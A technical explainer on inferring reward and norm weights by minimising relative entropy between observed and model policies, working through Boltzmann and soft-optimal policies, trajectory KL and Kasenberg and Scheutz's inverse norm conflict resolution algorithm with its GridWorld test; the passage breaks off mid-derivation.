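# Relative entropy between observed and model policies as an objective for inferring reward and norm weights

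## Policies, weights and relative entropy

Relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. An observer can use it to infer what an agent cares about. The observer records what the agent does and builds a model that predicts the agent's behaviour from a set of weights, such as how much the agent minds a delay or breaking a rule. The observer then searches for the weights that minimise the relative entropy between the recorded behaviour and the model's prediction.

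The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the rewards and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to merge onto a congested freeway. Recordings of earlier drivers on entry ramps can show how a typical driver weighs speed against safety.

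A learner could also copy the drivers without inferring what they want. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the drawback with the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. If the robot has only memorised the expert's turns, it has no basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never visited. It can plan a route from there if it has inferred that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs.

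The same reasoning applies to norms. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm minimises a cost based on relative entropy to learn from demonstrations how much weight an agent gives to each of several moral or social norms.

### Markov decision processes

Most work in this area describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state, picks an action, and receives a reward or penalty. It then moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

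Gammelli and colleagues use the example of a shop that can hold at most two units of an item. The state is the stock in hand and the action is the number of units to order. Daily demand is random, with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for zero, one and two units. Each day the shop pays 1 for every unit it orders, plus the square of the gap between its stock and the demand. Over three days, the cheapest rule is to order one unit when the shop has no stock and nothing otherwise.

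A rule of this kind is a policy. A policy may involve chance, so π(a | s) denotes the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The setup also includes the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the probability μ₀(s) of starting in each state s, and the cost c(s, a). A reward is a cost with the sign reversed. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs by multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ.

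It often helps to know how much time a policy spends in each state. The occupancy of a state adds up the probability of being there at each step, with discounting:

ρ(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

The occupancy of a state-action pair is ρ(s) × π(a | s). Multiplying each pair's occupancy by its reward and summing over all pairs gives the policy's expected total reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this splits the evaluation of a policy into two steps: computing the occupancies, which do not depend on the rewards, and then computing the total, which is linear in the rewards.

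The weights enter through the cost. A common assumption makes it a weighted sum of features:

c(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₖfₖ(s, a)

The shop example has two features, the number of units ordered and the squared gap between stock and demand, each with a weight of 1. An observer who knew the pattern of demand but not the costs would try to find the two weights that explain the shop's orders. Real applications can have many more features. Arora and Doshi cite a helicopter controller that learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features. For norms, a feature can indicate that an action breaks a norm, and its weight measures how serious the breach is.

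The observed policy is the observer's estimate of the probability that the demonstrator takes each action in each state. In the simplest case, this estimate is the fraction of recorded visits to the state on which the demonstrator took that action. The model policy is the distribution over actions in each state that a particular set of weights predicts.

### How weights turn into a policy

An observer can predict an agent's behavior from its weights only by also assuming how the agent chooses actions. Skalse and Abate find that most algorithms for inferring rewards assume the agent's policy is optimal, Boltzmann or soft-optimal.

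An optimal policy takes only the actions of lowest expected cost. Write L(s, a) for the lowest expected total cost the agent can achieve if it starts in s, takes a, and chooses as well as possible from then on. It satisfies

L(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) min L(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the minimum over next actions a′. On the shop's last day, with an empty shelf, ordering nothing has an expected cost of 1.5, ordering one unit 1.3 and ordering two 3.1. The optimal policy orders one unit every time.

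Skalse and Abate apply the requirement in every state, so a policy that chooses badly in states it never visits is not optimal by their definition, even if it reaches the lowest possible total cost. If two actions tie for the lowest cost, any mixture of them is optimal, so the weights alone do not determine the model's prediction. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a version of the model in which the policy takes every optimal action with positive probability, but this version does not specify those probabilities.

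A Boltzmann policy allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

π(a | s) = exp(−β L(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β L(s, a′))

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the policy favours cheaper actions. With β = 1, the shop with an empty shelf on its last day would order nothing 41% of the time, one unit 50% of the time and two units 8% of the time. With β = 10, it would order one unit 88% of the time and almost never order two. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches an optimal one. Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, although in their formula, as here, a larger β means less randomness. Some other papers use β for the reciprocal.

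A soft-optimal policy looks similar but rests on a different idea. The agent maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, namely 1/β times the entropy of its action distribution at each step. (Entropy, −Σ P(x) log P(x), is zero for a certain outcome and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.) Skalse and Abate call this maximal causal entropy and write α for the weight on the bonus, which is 1/β here. The solution has the same exponential form, with L replaced by a "soft" cost M that already includes future bonuses:

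M(s, a) = c(s, a) − (γ/β) Σ T(s′ | s, a) log Σ exp(−β M(s′, a′))

Boltzmann and soft-optimal policies differ only when the agent has further choices ahead. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single exit, which gives a reward of −1, and another leads to a room with ten exits, each of which gives −1.1. All other rewards are 0, and β and γ both equal 1. A Boltzmann agent compares −1 with −1.1 and slightly prefers the door to the single exit, choosing it with probability 0.52. A soft-optimal agent adds an entropy bonus of log 10, about 2.3, for the ten exits and picks that door 90% of the time. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also notes that a soft-optimal policy may take suboptimal actions with high probability.

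Skalse and Abate defend this as a description of limited reasoning. They imagine a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. A traveller who expects to make occasional mistakes may sensibly prefer the direct train because it leaves more room for error.

### A choice between two norms

A single decision can show most of what relative entropy does. Suppose a delivery driver has two options, each of which breaks a norm. Action a, stopping in the cycle lane, breaks norm 1, with violation cost w₁. Action b, parking further away and delivering late, breaks norm 2, with violation cost w₂. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) addresses such conflicts. It describes agents that, when they cannot obey every norm, obey as many important ones as they can with minimal violation cost.

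Only the relative size of the two costs matters to an optimal agent, so fix w₁ + w₂ = 1. An optimal driver always takes a if w₁ is below one half and always takes b if it is above. At exactly one half, any mixture is optimal. A Boltzmann driver takes a with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(w₂ − w₁)))

With w₁ = 0.3, this is 0.69 at β = 2 and 0.98 at β = 10. The soft-optimal driver behaves exactly the same way because there are no later choices to consider.

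The observer watches ten deliveries, and the driver takes a in eight of them, so the observed policy is (0.8, 0.2). This suggests that the driver minds breaking norm 1 less than breaking norm 2. A model with equal weights, w₁ = w₂ = ½, and a Boltzmann policy predicts (0.5, 0.5) for any β. Relative entropy measures how far that prediction is from the observed policy.

### Relative entropy

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the measure in 1951. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

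D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

with natural logarithms. At each outcome the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and it averages these logarithms using P. For the driver, the relative entropy from the observed policy to the even-handed model is

D(observed‖model) = 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

The second term is negative, because the model gives b more probability than the driver did. The sum as a whole can never be negative. The proof needs only the fact that log x ≤ x − 1, with equality at x = 1. Over the outcomes where P(x) is above zero,

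−D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ Σ P(x)(Q(x)/P(x) − 1) = Σ Q(x) − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the probabilities Q(x) sum to at most 1 over any set of outcomes. For D to be zero, both inequalities must be equalities, which requires Q(x) = P(x) everywhere. A relative entropy of zero therefore means that the model reproduces the observed distribution exactly.

Swapping the two arguments changes the answer:

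D(model‖observed) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223

Relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it is asymmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. D(observed‖model) is the observed-to-model divergence, which many authors call forward KL. D(model‖observed) is the model-to-observed divergence, or reverse KL. The choice between them matters because they can favour different weights.

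Expanding the logarithm of the ratio gives another useful form:

D(P‖Q) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x) − (−Σ P(x) log P(x))

The first part is the cross-entropy of P and Q, and the part in brackets is the entropy of P. For the driver, the cross-entropy is 0.693 and the entropy of the observed policy is 0.500, so the relative entropy is again 0.193. When an observer measures from the observed policy to the model, only the cross-entropy affects the search, because the entropy of the observed policy does not depend on the weights. When the observer measures from the model to the observed policy, both the cross-entropy and the entropy change with the weights. For the even-handed model, they are 0.916 and 0.693.

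If P(x) = 0, the term for x counts as zero by convention, because p log p approaches zero as p does. If P(x) > 0 and Q(x) = 0, the ratio has a zero denominator, and the relative entropy is infinite by the usual convention, though some authors call it undefined. Either way, for a finite set of outcomes, D(P‖Q) is finite only if the support of P, the set of outcomes to which P gives more than zero probability, lies inside the support of Q.

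For the driver, this comes up as soon as the observer assumes an optimal policy. With w₁ = 0.3 the model policy is (1, 0). The driver took b twice, the model gives b no chance at all, and the observed-to-model divergence is infinite. In the other direction the missing action drops out and D(model‖observed) = log(1/0.8) = 0.223. (The even-handed model has exactly the same value, an accident of the eight-to-two split.)

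Boltzmann policies never cause the first of these problems because, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, they take every action with positive probability, while optimal policies do not. But the divergence in the opposite direction, from model to observed, can still be infinite. If the driver had taken a in all ten deliveries, the observed policy would give b zero probability, and this divergence would be infinite for every Boltzmann model with finite β, even though ten deliveries don't prove that the driver would never choose b. Observers can smooth the counts or change the model, but these remedies affect the weights differently.

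### From single states to whole trajectories

An agent usually acts in many states, so the observer has to combine the comparisons across them. Each policy defines a probability distribution over trajectories, which are full records of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on). A natural way to combine the comparisons is to take the relative entropy between the two policies' distributions.

At first sight this requires a comparison of every possible history, but most of the work disappears. The probability of a trajectory under a policy π is a product:

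μ₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Divide this product for one policy by the same product for another. The starting probability and every transition probability appear in both, so they cancel and only the ratios of action probabilities remain. The logarithm turns the product of ratios into a sum over time steps. Averaging each term over the actions available in a state gives the relative entropy between the two policies in that state. The result, with π₁ as the first policy and π₂ as the second, is

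D(trajectories of π₁‖trajectories of π₂) = Σₜ E[D(π₁(· | sₜ)‖π₂(· | sₜ))]

where the expectation E is over the states that π₁ visits. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove this line by line for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They needed it to train language models on whole conversations, but the proof holds for any Markov decision process of that kind. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) contains the same derivation for continuous actions with Gaussian distributions, and writes each step's contribution as a cross-entropy minus an entropy.

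We can check this with the delivery driver example. Suppose that if the driver takes action a on the first delivery, there is a 50% chance of a second delivery with the same choice of actions. Otherwise the day ends, so there are four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Observed probability | Model probability | Term in D(observed‖model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, end | 0.20 | 0.500 | −0.183 |
| a, end | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
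| a, then a | 0.32 | 0.125 | 0.301 |
| a, then b | 0.08 | 0.125 | −0.036 |

The terms add up to 0.270, and the shortcut gives the same figure. The driver always faces the first choice and faces the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the driver faces 1.4 choices on average, and 1.4 × 0.193 = 0.270.

The even chance of a second delivery cancelled out of every ratio, but it still matters because it affects how often the driver reaches the second choice. The policy in the first position sets these frequencies. In the model-to-observed direction, the even-handed model reaches the second delivery with probability 0.25, and the total is 1.25 × 0.223 = 0.279. The direction therefore changes which states contribute most to the total, as well as the comparison within each state. It also changes what data the observer needs, since a model policy may visit states in which nobody has recorded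 the demonstrator. If the term for any state that the first policy reaches is infinite, the whole sum is infinite.

Lang and colleagues also write the sum state by state, multiplying each state's relative entropy by the probability of reaching it. Without these probabilities, the sum is a different quantity, in which a state that the demonstrator entered once counts as much as one it entered a thousand times.

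If the task has no fixed end, the sum of relative entropies over steps can grow without limit, and discounting keeps it finite. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) multiplies the relative entropy at step t by γᵗ. Cancelling the transition probabilities does not produce this factor, but one justification is to suppose that every trajectory stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. The stopping probabilities are the same for both policies, so they also cancel. Under this assumption, a trajectory reaches step t with probability γᵗ, and the multiplier on each state becomes its occupancy.

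All of this assumes that both policies act in the same environment. *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives a more general formula for two processes whose transitions may differ. In that formula, the ratio of transition probabilities stays inside the logarithm. If an observer compares whole trajectories using a wrong model of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, the total therefore combines error from the weights with error from that model. The total alone does not separate the two.

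## An algorithm that learns norm weights by minimising relative entropy

Kasenberg and Scheutz designed inverse norm conflict resolution to infer the weights of norms by watching an agent that already makes trade-offs between them. It reverses their earlier algorithm, from *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, which takes a list of norms, each with a weight that someone has to choose, and works out how an agent should act when it cannot obey them all. The example in that paper is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk over people (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and don't let humans come to harm (40,000).

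### Writing norms so that a program can track them

Both algorithms express norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to propositional logic. G means "now and at every later step", F means "now or at some later step", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". "Never enter the bad cell" becomes G ¬badCell, and "Don't leave the shop until you have paid" could be ¬left U paid. Each state of the environment has a list of the basic propositions that are true there, so a formula is either true or false for any infinite run through the environment.

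Whether a shopper at the exit is about to break the shop norm depends on whether they paid earlier, and their position alone doesn't show that. A Markov decision process has no memory beyond the current state, so the state has to include whether the shopper has paid.

The algorithm therefore converts each formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite state machine that reads the propositions one step at a time and uses its state to record what matters for the norm. For the shop, it must distinguish shoppers who have not yet paid, have paid, or left without paying. An infinite run satisfies the norm if the machine visits certain states only finitely often and certain others infinitely often.

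A product state combines the state of the environment with the current state of every automaton:

z = (s, q₁, q₂, …, q_N)

where N is the number of norms. An agent that knows z needs no further history to decide what to do, so the standard methods for Markov decision processes apply again. The observed policy and the model policy are both distributions over actions in each product state.

### The cost of breaking a norm

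Kasenberg and Scheutz call it a norm conflict when the agent has zero probability of satisfying all its norms. Maximising that probability is then useless, because it is zero under every policy. They instead give each run a violation cost, which is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one must delete for the remaining run to satisfy the norm.

Suppose an agent with the norm G ¬badCell spends steps 1 and 2 in the bad cell and never returns. Deleting those two steps leaves a run that satisfies the norm, so with γ = 0.9 the violation cost is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. An agent that stays in the bad cell forever has a violation cost of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Without discounting, that violation cost would be infinite, and the algorithm could not compare two runs that both break a norm infinitely often.

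The total cost of a run is the weighted sum of its violation costs for the separate norms. This makes the seriousness of a violation depend mainly on how long it lasts. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that this probably isn't true of real moral norms, and they expect their approach to work with other definitions.

To find the cheapest behaviour, the algorithm gives the agent an additional choice at each step. After seeing the next state, the agent decides for each norm whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending norm i costs wᵢ and leaves that norm's automaton where it was, as if the step had not happened. Let uᵢ equal 1 if the agent suspends norm i and 0 if it keeps it. The lowest expected cost of taking action a in product state z is then

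L(z, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) min [ Σ wᵢuᵢ + γ min L(z′, a′) ]

where the outer minimum is over the suspensions and the inner one over the next action. From some product states, no amount of suspending can lead to a run that satisfies the norms, and there the algorithm uses the maximum cost, Σ wᵢ/(1 − γ). It computes the other values by value iteration, which starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the numbers settle.

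The inverse algorithm also needs to know how much each norm contributes. Let Vᵢ(z, a) be the expected violation cost for norm i if the agent takes a in z and acts optimally afterwards. Then

L(z, a) = w₁V₁(z, a) + w₂V₂(z, a) + … + w_N V_N(z, a)

These violation costs resemble the features of an ordinary reward function, except that they can change with the weights, because different weights may lead to different optimal behaviour after action a and therefore to different violations.

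### The observed policy and the model policy

The inverse algorithm takes a set of recorded runs and a list of candidate norms. It first replays each run through the automata to find the product state at every step. Then, for each product state in the record, it lists every action the demonstrator took there.

Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, so they treat every action on this list as permissible. The observed policy gives each of them the same probability:

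observed(a | z) = 1/(number of different actions seen in z)

and gives zero to all others. In a product state that never appears in the record, it gives every available action the same probability. For the delivery driver who stopped in the cycle lane (a) eight times and parked further away (b) twice, this observed policy is (0.5, 0.5).

The model policy is the Boltzmann policy for the violation costs, so it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(−β L(z, a)). The algorithm uses this policy in place of the optimal one because it varies smoothly with the costs and gives every action a nonzero probability.

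As in the driver's case, only the relative sizes of the weights matter to an optimal agent, so the algorithm requires them to be non-negative and to sum to one. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does change the Boltzmann policy, in the same way as changing β, so fixing the sum gives β a definite meaning.

### The objective

In each product state the algorithm computes the relative entropy from the observed policy to the model policy:

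C(z) = D(observed(· | z)‖model(· | z))

It then adds these up along the paths that the observed policy would follow from the initial state, with discounting:

J(w) = E[Σₜ γᵗ C(zₜ)]

The algorithm searches for the weights that minimise J(w). J(w) is close to the discounted relative entropy between whole trajectories, with the observed policy as the first argument. The expectation is taken under the observed policy and the transition probabilities, neither of which depends on the weights. Changing the weights therefore changes the mismatch in each state, but not how much each state counts.

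Kasenberg and Scheutz say that the formula for C(z) applies to product states that occur in the recorded runs, and then that they set C(z) to zero "in all such states". Taken literally, this would make the objective zero for all weights, leaving the algorithm nothing to learn from. They almost certainly mean the states that do not occur in the recorded runs. The observed policy in those states is only a placeholder, and counting it would favour weights that make the agent indifferent between all its actions.

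### Moving the weights downhill

The algorithm minimises J(w) by gradient descent. It works out how the objective changes with each weight, moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. For a single product state, substituting the Boltzmann formula into the relative entropy gives

C(z) = β Σ observed(a | z) L(z, a) + log Σ exp(−β L(z, a)) + a constant

where the constant is minus the entropy of the observed policy. Differentiating with respect to wᵢ, while treating the violation costs V as fixed, gives

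β [ Σ observed(a | z) Vᵢ(z, a) − Σ model(a | z) Vᵢ(z, a) ]

The first sum is how much the observed policy violates norm i on average, and the second is how much the model policy does. If the demonstrator violates the norm more than the model predicts, the gradient is positive and the algorithm lowers that norm's weight. If the demonstrator violates it less, the algorithm raises the weight.

In the driver's case, action a violates norm 1 for one step and action b violates norm 2 for one step. Suppose the current weights are (0.3, 0.7) and β = 2. The model policy then takes a with probability 0.69. The gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.69) = −0.38 for the first weight and +0.38 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are (0.338, 0.662).

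In a longer task, the gradient of the whole objective follows the same recursion as the objective. The gradient at each product state is the gradient of that state's own term plus γ times the expected gradient at the next state.

This calculation leaves out the effect of the weights on V. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge the omission and report that the approximation works well in practice. The likely reason is that, in a finite environment, V changes only when a change in the weights makes a different course of action optimal. Between those switching points V is constant, so its derivative and the omitted term are both zero. The approximation can fail only at the switching points, where the objective may have a kink.

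The objective is convex between switching points, so it has no separate valleys there, but it may not be convex across them. Gradient descent could therefore settle on weights that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

After each step, the weights may no longer sum to one, and some may be negative. The algorithm corrects this by projection, replacing them with the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to one. For example, if a step produces (0.75, 0.35, −0.05), the projection subtracts 0.05 from each weight and sets the negative result to zero, which gives (0.70, 0.30, 0). The algorithm can therefore assign a norm a weight of exactly zero.

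In each round, the algorithm updates the violation costs, the objective and the gradient once, then adjusts the weights, because solving for the violation costs from scratch after every step would be slow. Early steps therefore use violation costs that have not yet converged, so the argument for ignoring the missing term holds exactly only near the end of the search.

### The GridWorld test

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell. The top-left cell is good and the cell between them is bad, so the shortest route to the good cell goes through the bad one. The agent can try to move north, south, east or west. It succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise moves in one of the other three directions. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is.

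The demonstrator has two norms, G goodCell with weight w₁ and G ¬badCell with weight w₂. It breaks the first at every step it spends outside the good cell, and the second at every step it spends in the bad one. Its best route depends on the ratio w₂/w₁:

- Below about 1.82, it goes straight up through the bad cell.
- Between 1.82 and 9.5, it tries to go around through the centre.
- Between 9.5 and 14, it takes the long way along the right-hand side.
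- Above 14, it gives up on the good cell and only avoids the bad one.

The researchers picked one pair of weights from each of these four regimes and used their earlier algorithm to produce demonstrations, each with ten episodes of ten steps. They also gave the inverse algorithm two distractor norms that the demonstrator did not have: G ¬goodCell (stay out of the good cell), with weight w₃, and G badCell (stay in the bad cell), with weight w₄. They set β to 150 and the step size to 0.00001. The search stopped when all changes fell below one millionth or after 10,000 rounds.

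| Regime | Actual w₁, w₂ | Actual w₂/w₁ | Recovered w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ | Recovered w₂/w₁ | Recovered policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 | 0.5 | correct |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 | 2.1 | correct |
| 3 | 0.08, 0.92 | 11.5 | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 | 11.0 | correct |
| 4 | 0.06, 0.94 | 15.7 | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 | no finite value | wrong in some states |

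The algorithm found the right regime each time. In the first three regimes, the recovered weights produced the demonstrator's policy in every cell, including the bottom-right cell in regime 1, where no actions had been demonstrated. The weights were less accurate. In regime 1 the demonstrator weighted both norms equally, but the algorithm gave the good-cell norm twice the weight of the other. Kasenberg and Scheutz expected such errors, since the demonstrations are the only evidence about the weights, and say that more varied demonstrations give better estimates.

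The result for regime 4 is worse than the regime label suggests. At every step the agent is either in the good cell or outside it, so the violation costs of G goodCell and G ¬goodCell always add up to the same constant. The same is true of the two norms about the bad cell. The total cost is therefore

a constant + (w₁ − w₃)V₁ + (w₂ − w₄)V₂

and only the differences affect the agent's choices. In regime 4 the demonstrator's value of w₁ − w₃ was 0.06, and the recovered value is −0.066. The demonstrator slightly preferred the good cell but didn't think it worth the risk. An agent with the recovered weights would pay a small price to stay out of it. The algorithm still gets credit for the right regime, because a w₁ of zero counts as regime 4 whatever the distractor weights are.

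Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β was too low. They find that a higher β with a smaller step size gives better results but takes longer. At β = 150, an action that costs 0.02 more than another is still about 5% as likely, so the model policy is close to optimal only when actions differ enough in cost.

This could be a bigger problem with norms of very unequal importance. If we rescale the vacuum-cleaning robot's four weights to sum to one, the weight for clean rooms is about 0.000025. At β = 150, one extra step with a dirty room would then change the odds between two actions by less than half a percent. That norm would barely affect the model policy, although an optimal agent would still act on it whenever nothing more important was at stake.

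The experiment shows that the method can work on a small problem when its assumptions hold. It used one pair of weights per regime and an optimal demonstrator. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not report results for demonstrators that make mistakes.

### What the uniform observed policy leaves out

The driver took a on eight deliveries and b on two, but the observed policy is (0.5, 0.5). The objective is then

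D(observed‖model) = 0.5 log(0.5/p) + 0.5 log(0.5/(1 − p))

where p is the probability that the model policy takes a. This is smallest at p = 0.5, which requires w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 whatever the value of β. An observer who kept the actual frequencies would look for p = 0.8. With β = 10, that gives w₁ = 0.43 and w₂ = 0.57, so the driver minds breaking norm 2 more.

A nine-to-one split of deliveries in either direction would also give equal weights. If the driver took a every time, the observed policy would be (1, 0) and the best fit would be w₁ = 0. For this choice, the algorithm can return only 0, 0.5 or 1 for w₁, so a single exception to an otherwise consistent record moves w₁ from 0 or 1 to 0.5.

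Kasenberg and Scheutz discard the counts because they assume that the demonstrator acts optimally and, like their earlier algorithm, chooses uniformly among equally good actions. An optimal agent takes two different actions in the same state only if they are equally good, so under this assumption an eight-to-two split is due to chance, and (0.5, 0.5) is a better estimate of the demonstrator's policy than (0.8, 0.2). The GridWorld demonstrators did choose this way, so the test could not show what happens when the frequencies carry information.

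Short records can mislead the algorithm even when the demonstrator is optimal. If two actions are equally good and the demonstrator visits the state three times, there is a one in four chance that it takes the same action each time. The observed policy then gives the other action zero probability, and the algorithm searches for weights that make that action worse.

The damage from a demonstrator's occasional slips depends on what else is in the record. It can be small in the driver's single choice. At β = 150, even the true frequencies would give w₁ = 0.495, because a nearly optimal model can produce an eight-to-two split only if the two costs are almost equal. But when the same weights must explain many states, one slip can distort the whole fit. Suppose the demonstrator takes the better action 99 times and a worse one once, and the true weights make the worse action cost 0.1 more. With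 β = 150, the relative entropy in that state is about 0.09 if the observer uses the frequencies, but about 6.8 with the uniform observed policy, roughly seventy times as much. The algorithm may then choose worse weights for the other states to make the slip look reasonable.

Dropping the counts also changes how much each state matters. In the version of the example with a possible second delivery, the probability of reaching the second choice is 0.4 under the driver's actual frequencies, but 0.25 under the uniform observed policy. The objective uses 0.25, so it gives less weight to situations that the driver's usual choice leads to.

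Some methods for learning norms do use counts. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) reviews several that accept a behaviour as a norm only after enough repetitions. He also describes a Bayesian method by Cranefield and colleagues that calculates the odds that a norm exists, and that works even where agents regularly break the norm. These methods identify norms rather than weights, but unlike the uniform observed policy, they can treat a rare action as a violation.

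### Limits and later work

The running time of inverse norm conflict resolution grows exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm adds an automaton, which can multiply the number of product states by the number of states in the automaton. With two-state automata, the nine-cell grid and its four norms could have 9 × 2⁴ = 144 product states. Twenty such norms could multiply the number of environment states by about a million. With N norms, the agent also has 2ᴺ combinations of norms to suspend at each step. Kasenberg and Scheutz say this growth makes the method impractical on real systems and call for faster ways to resolve norm conflicts.

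In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scheutz and Little judged this line of work feasible only in small domains. Their method doesn't learn weights. If demonstrators always take the same action in a state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats all of them as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden unless it has evidence to the contrary.

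The newer learner keeps the central idea of the 2018 observed policy, that one sighting makes an action acceptable, and still ignores how often each action occurs. But it marks unfamiliar states as forbidden, whereas the 2018 algorithm lets the observed policy take any action in them and leaves them out of the fit.

Scheutz and Little tested their method in a simulated supermarket, where the task was to fetch a shopping basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had found a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 states where it had to make a decision. It could complete the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method took around 50 hours on the same task. Scheutz and Little did not compare their method with the 2018 algorithm. Their method also assumes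 that every action has a predictable result, which is not true of moves in the GridWorld.

The faster method is less useful in new conflicts, because an agent cannot work out which norm to break from a list of permitted actions for familiar states. Kasenberg and Scheutz wanted weights so that an agent could handle conflicts it had never seen.

The other limit Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge is that someone has to supply the candidate norms. If the demonstrator follows a norm missing from the list, the algorithm can only fit that norm's effects by adjusting the weights of the listed norms. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, planned to remove this limit by combining the algorithm with an earlier one that searches for norms. That search favours simple formulas that the demonstrator violates less than a randomly acting agent would. It produces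 a set of candidates, but the user is meant to pick only one. The combined method would find several norms and their weights together.

It is unclear how far this plan got. Scheutz and Little write that the group also developed a way to find a minimal set of norms whose best weights reproduce the observed behaviour. They cite the earlier search from 2017 for this, but Kasenberg describes that search as choosing a single norm. Scheutz and Little also say that the methods had formal guarantees, but the 2018 paper on learning weights does not prove that its search finds the best weights.

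Alcaraz correctly describes the 2018 algorithm as minimising relative entropy to find the importance of norms. But he also says it does not need predefined norms, which contradicts Kasenberg and Scheutz's own account.

More broadly, Alcaraz argues that methods of this kind often fail to separate a norm from the context in which it applies. The 2018 algorithm can include conditions in the formula for a norm, but it gives each norm one weight for all situations. Alcaraz describes a 2020 method by Guo and colleagues that lets the weights vary. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much each norm matters in the current state, then builds a reward function for that state from those weights.

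## The case for measuring from the observed policy to the model

Kasenberg and Scheutz put the observed policy first in the relative entropy, D(observed‖model). The main argument for this order is that minimising the divergence is maximum likelihood estimation if the observed policy matches the frequencies in the record. It finds the weights under which the recorded actions are most probable.

The driver's ten deliveries show the connection. A model that takes action a with probability p gives the recorded sequence, eight a's and two b's, a probability of p⁸(1 − p)². Taking the logarithm, reversing its sign and dividing by ten gives

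−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

This is the cross-entropy of the observed policy and the model, which differs from the relative entropy only by a constant. The weights that minimise the relative entropy therefore maximise the likelihood. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) states the objective of maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning in both forms.

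The connection also lets us interpret the size of the divergence. The even-handed model has a relative entropy of 0.193 per delivery, or 1.93 over ten. The record is therefore exp(1.93), or about 6.9, times as probable under a model that matches the observed frequencies as under the even-handed model. With a hundred deliveries and the same split, the factor would be more than 200 million.

An observer needs only samples of behaviour to use this objective. In a longer task, the transition probabilities again drop out, leaving the average of −log model(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs. The observer doesn't have to estimate the demonstrator's action probabilities in each state, which would be impossible to do reliably if the demonstrator visited most states once or not at all. The opposite direction requires those probabilities because its formula contains log observed(a | s).

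This justification doesn't apply to Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm, because the algorithm discards the counts. For the driver, it maximises the likelihood of five a's and five b's rather than the likelihood of the actions the observer saw.

### Matching the observed costs

For a single decision, suppose action a costs Σ wᵢfᵢ(a) and the model is a Boltzmann policy. The gradient of the relative entropy then has the same form as in the norm-weight algorithm:

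∂D/∂wᵢ = β [Σ observed(a) fᵢ(a) − Σ model(a) fᵢ(a)]

The gradient is zero when the model incurs each kind of cost as often, on average, as the demonstrator did. Differentiating again gives β² times the covariances of the features under the model. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the objective is convex, and gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum.

For the driver, matching the average violations of norm 1 means that the model must take a with probability 0.8. The odds are then 4 to 1, and the Boltzmann formula gives

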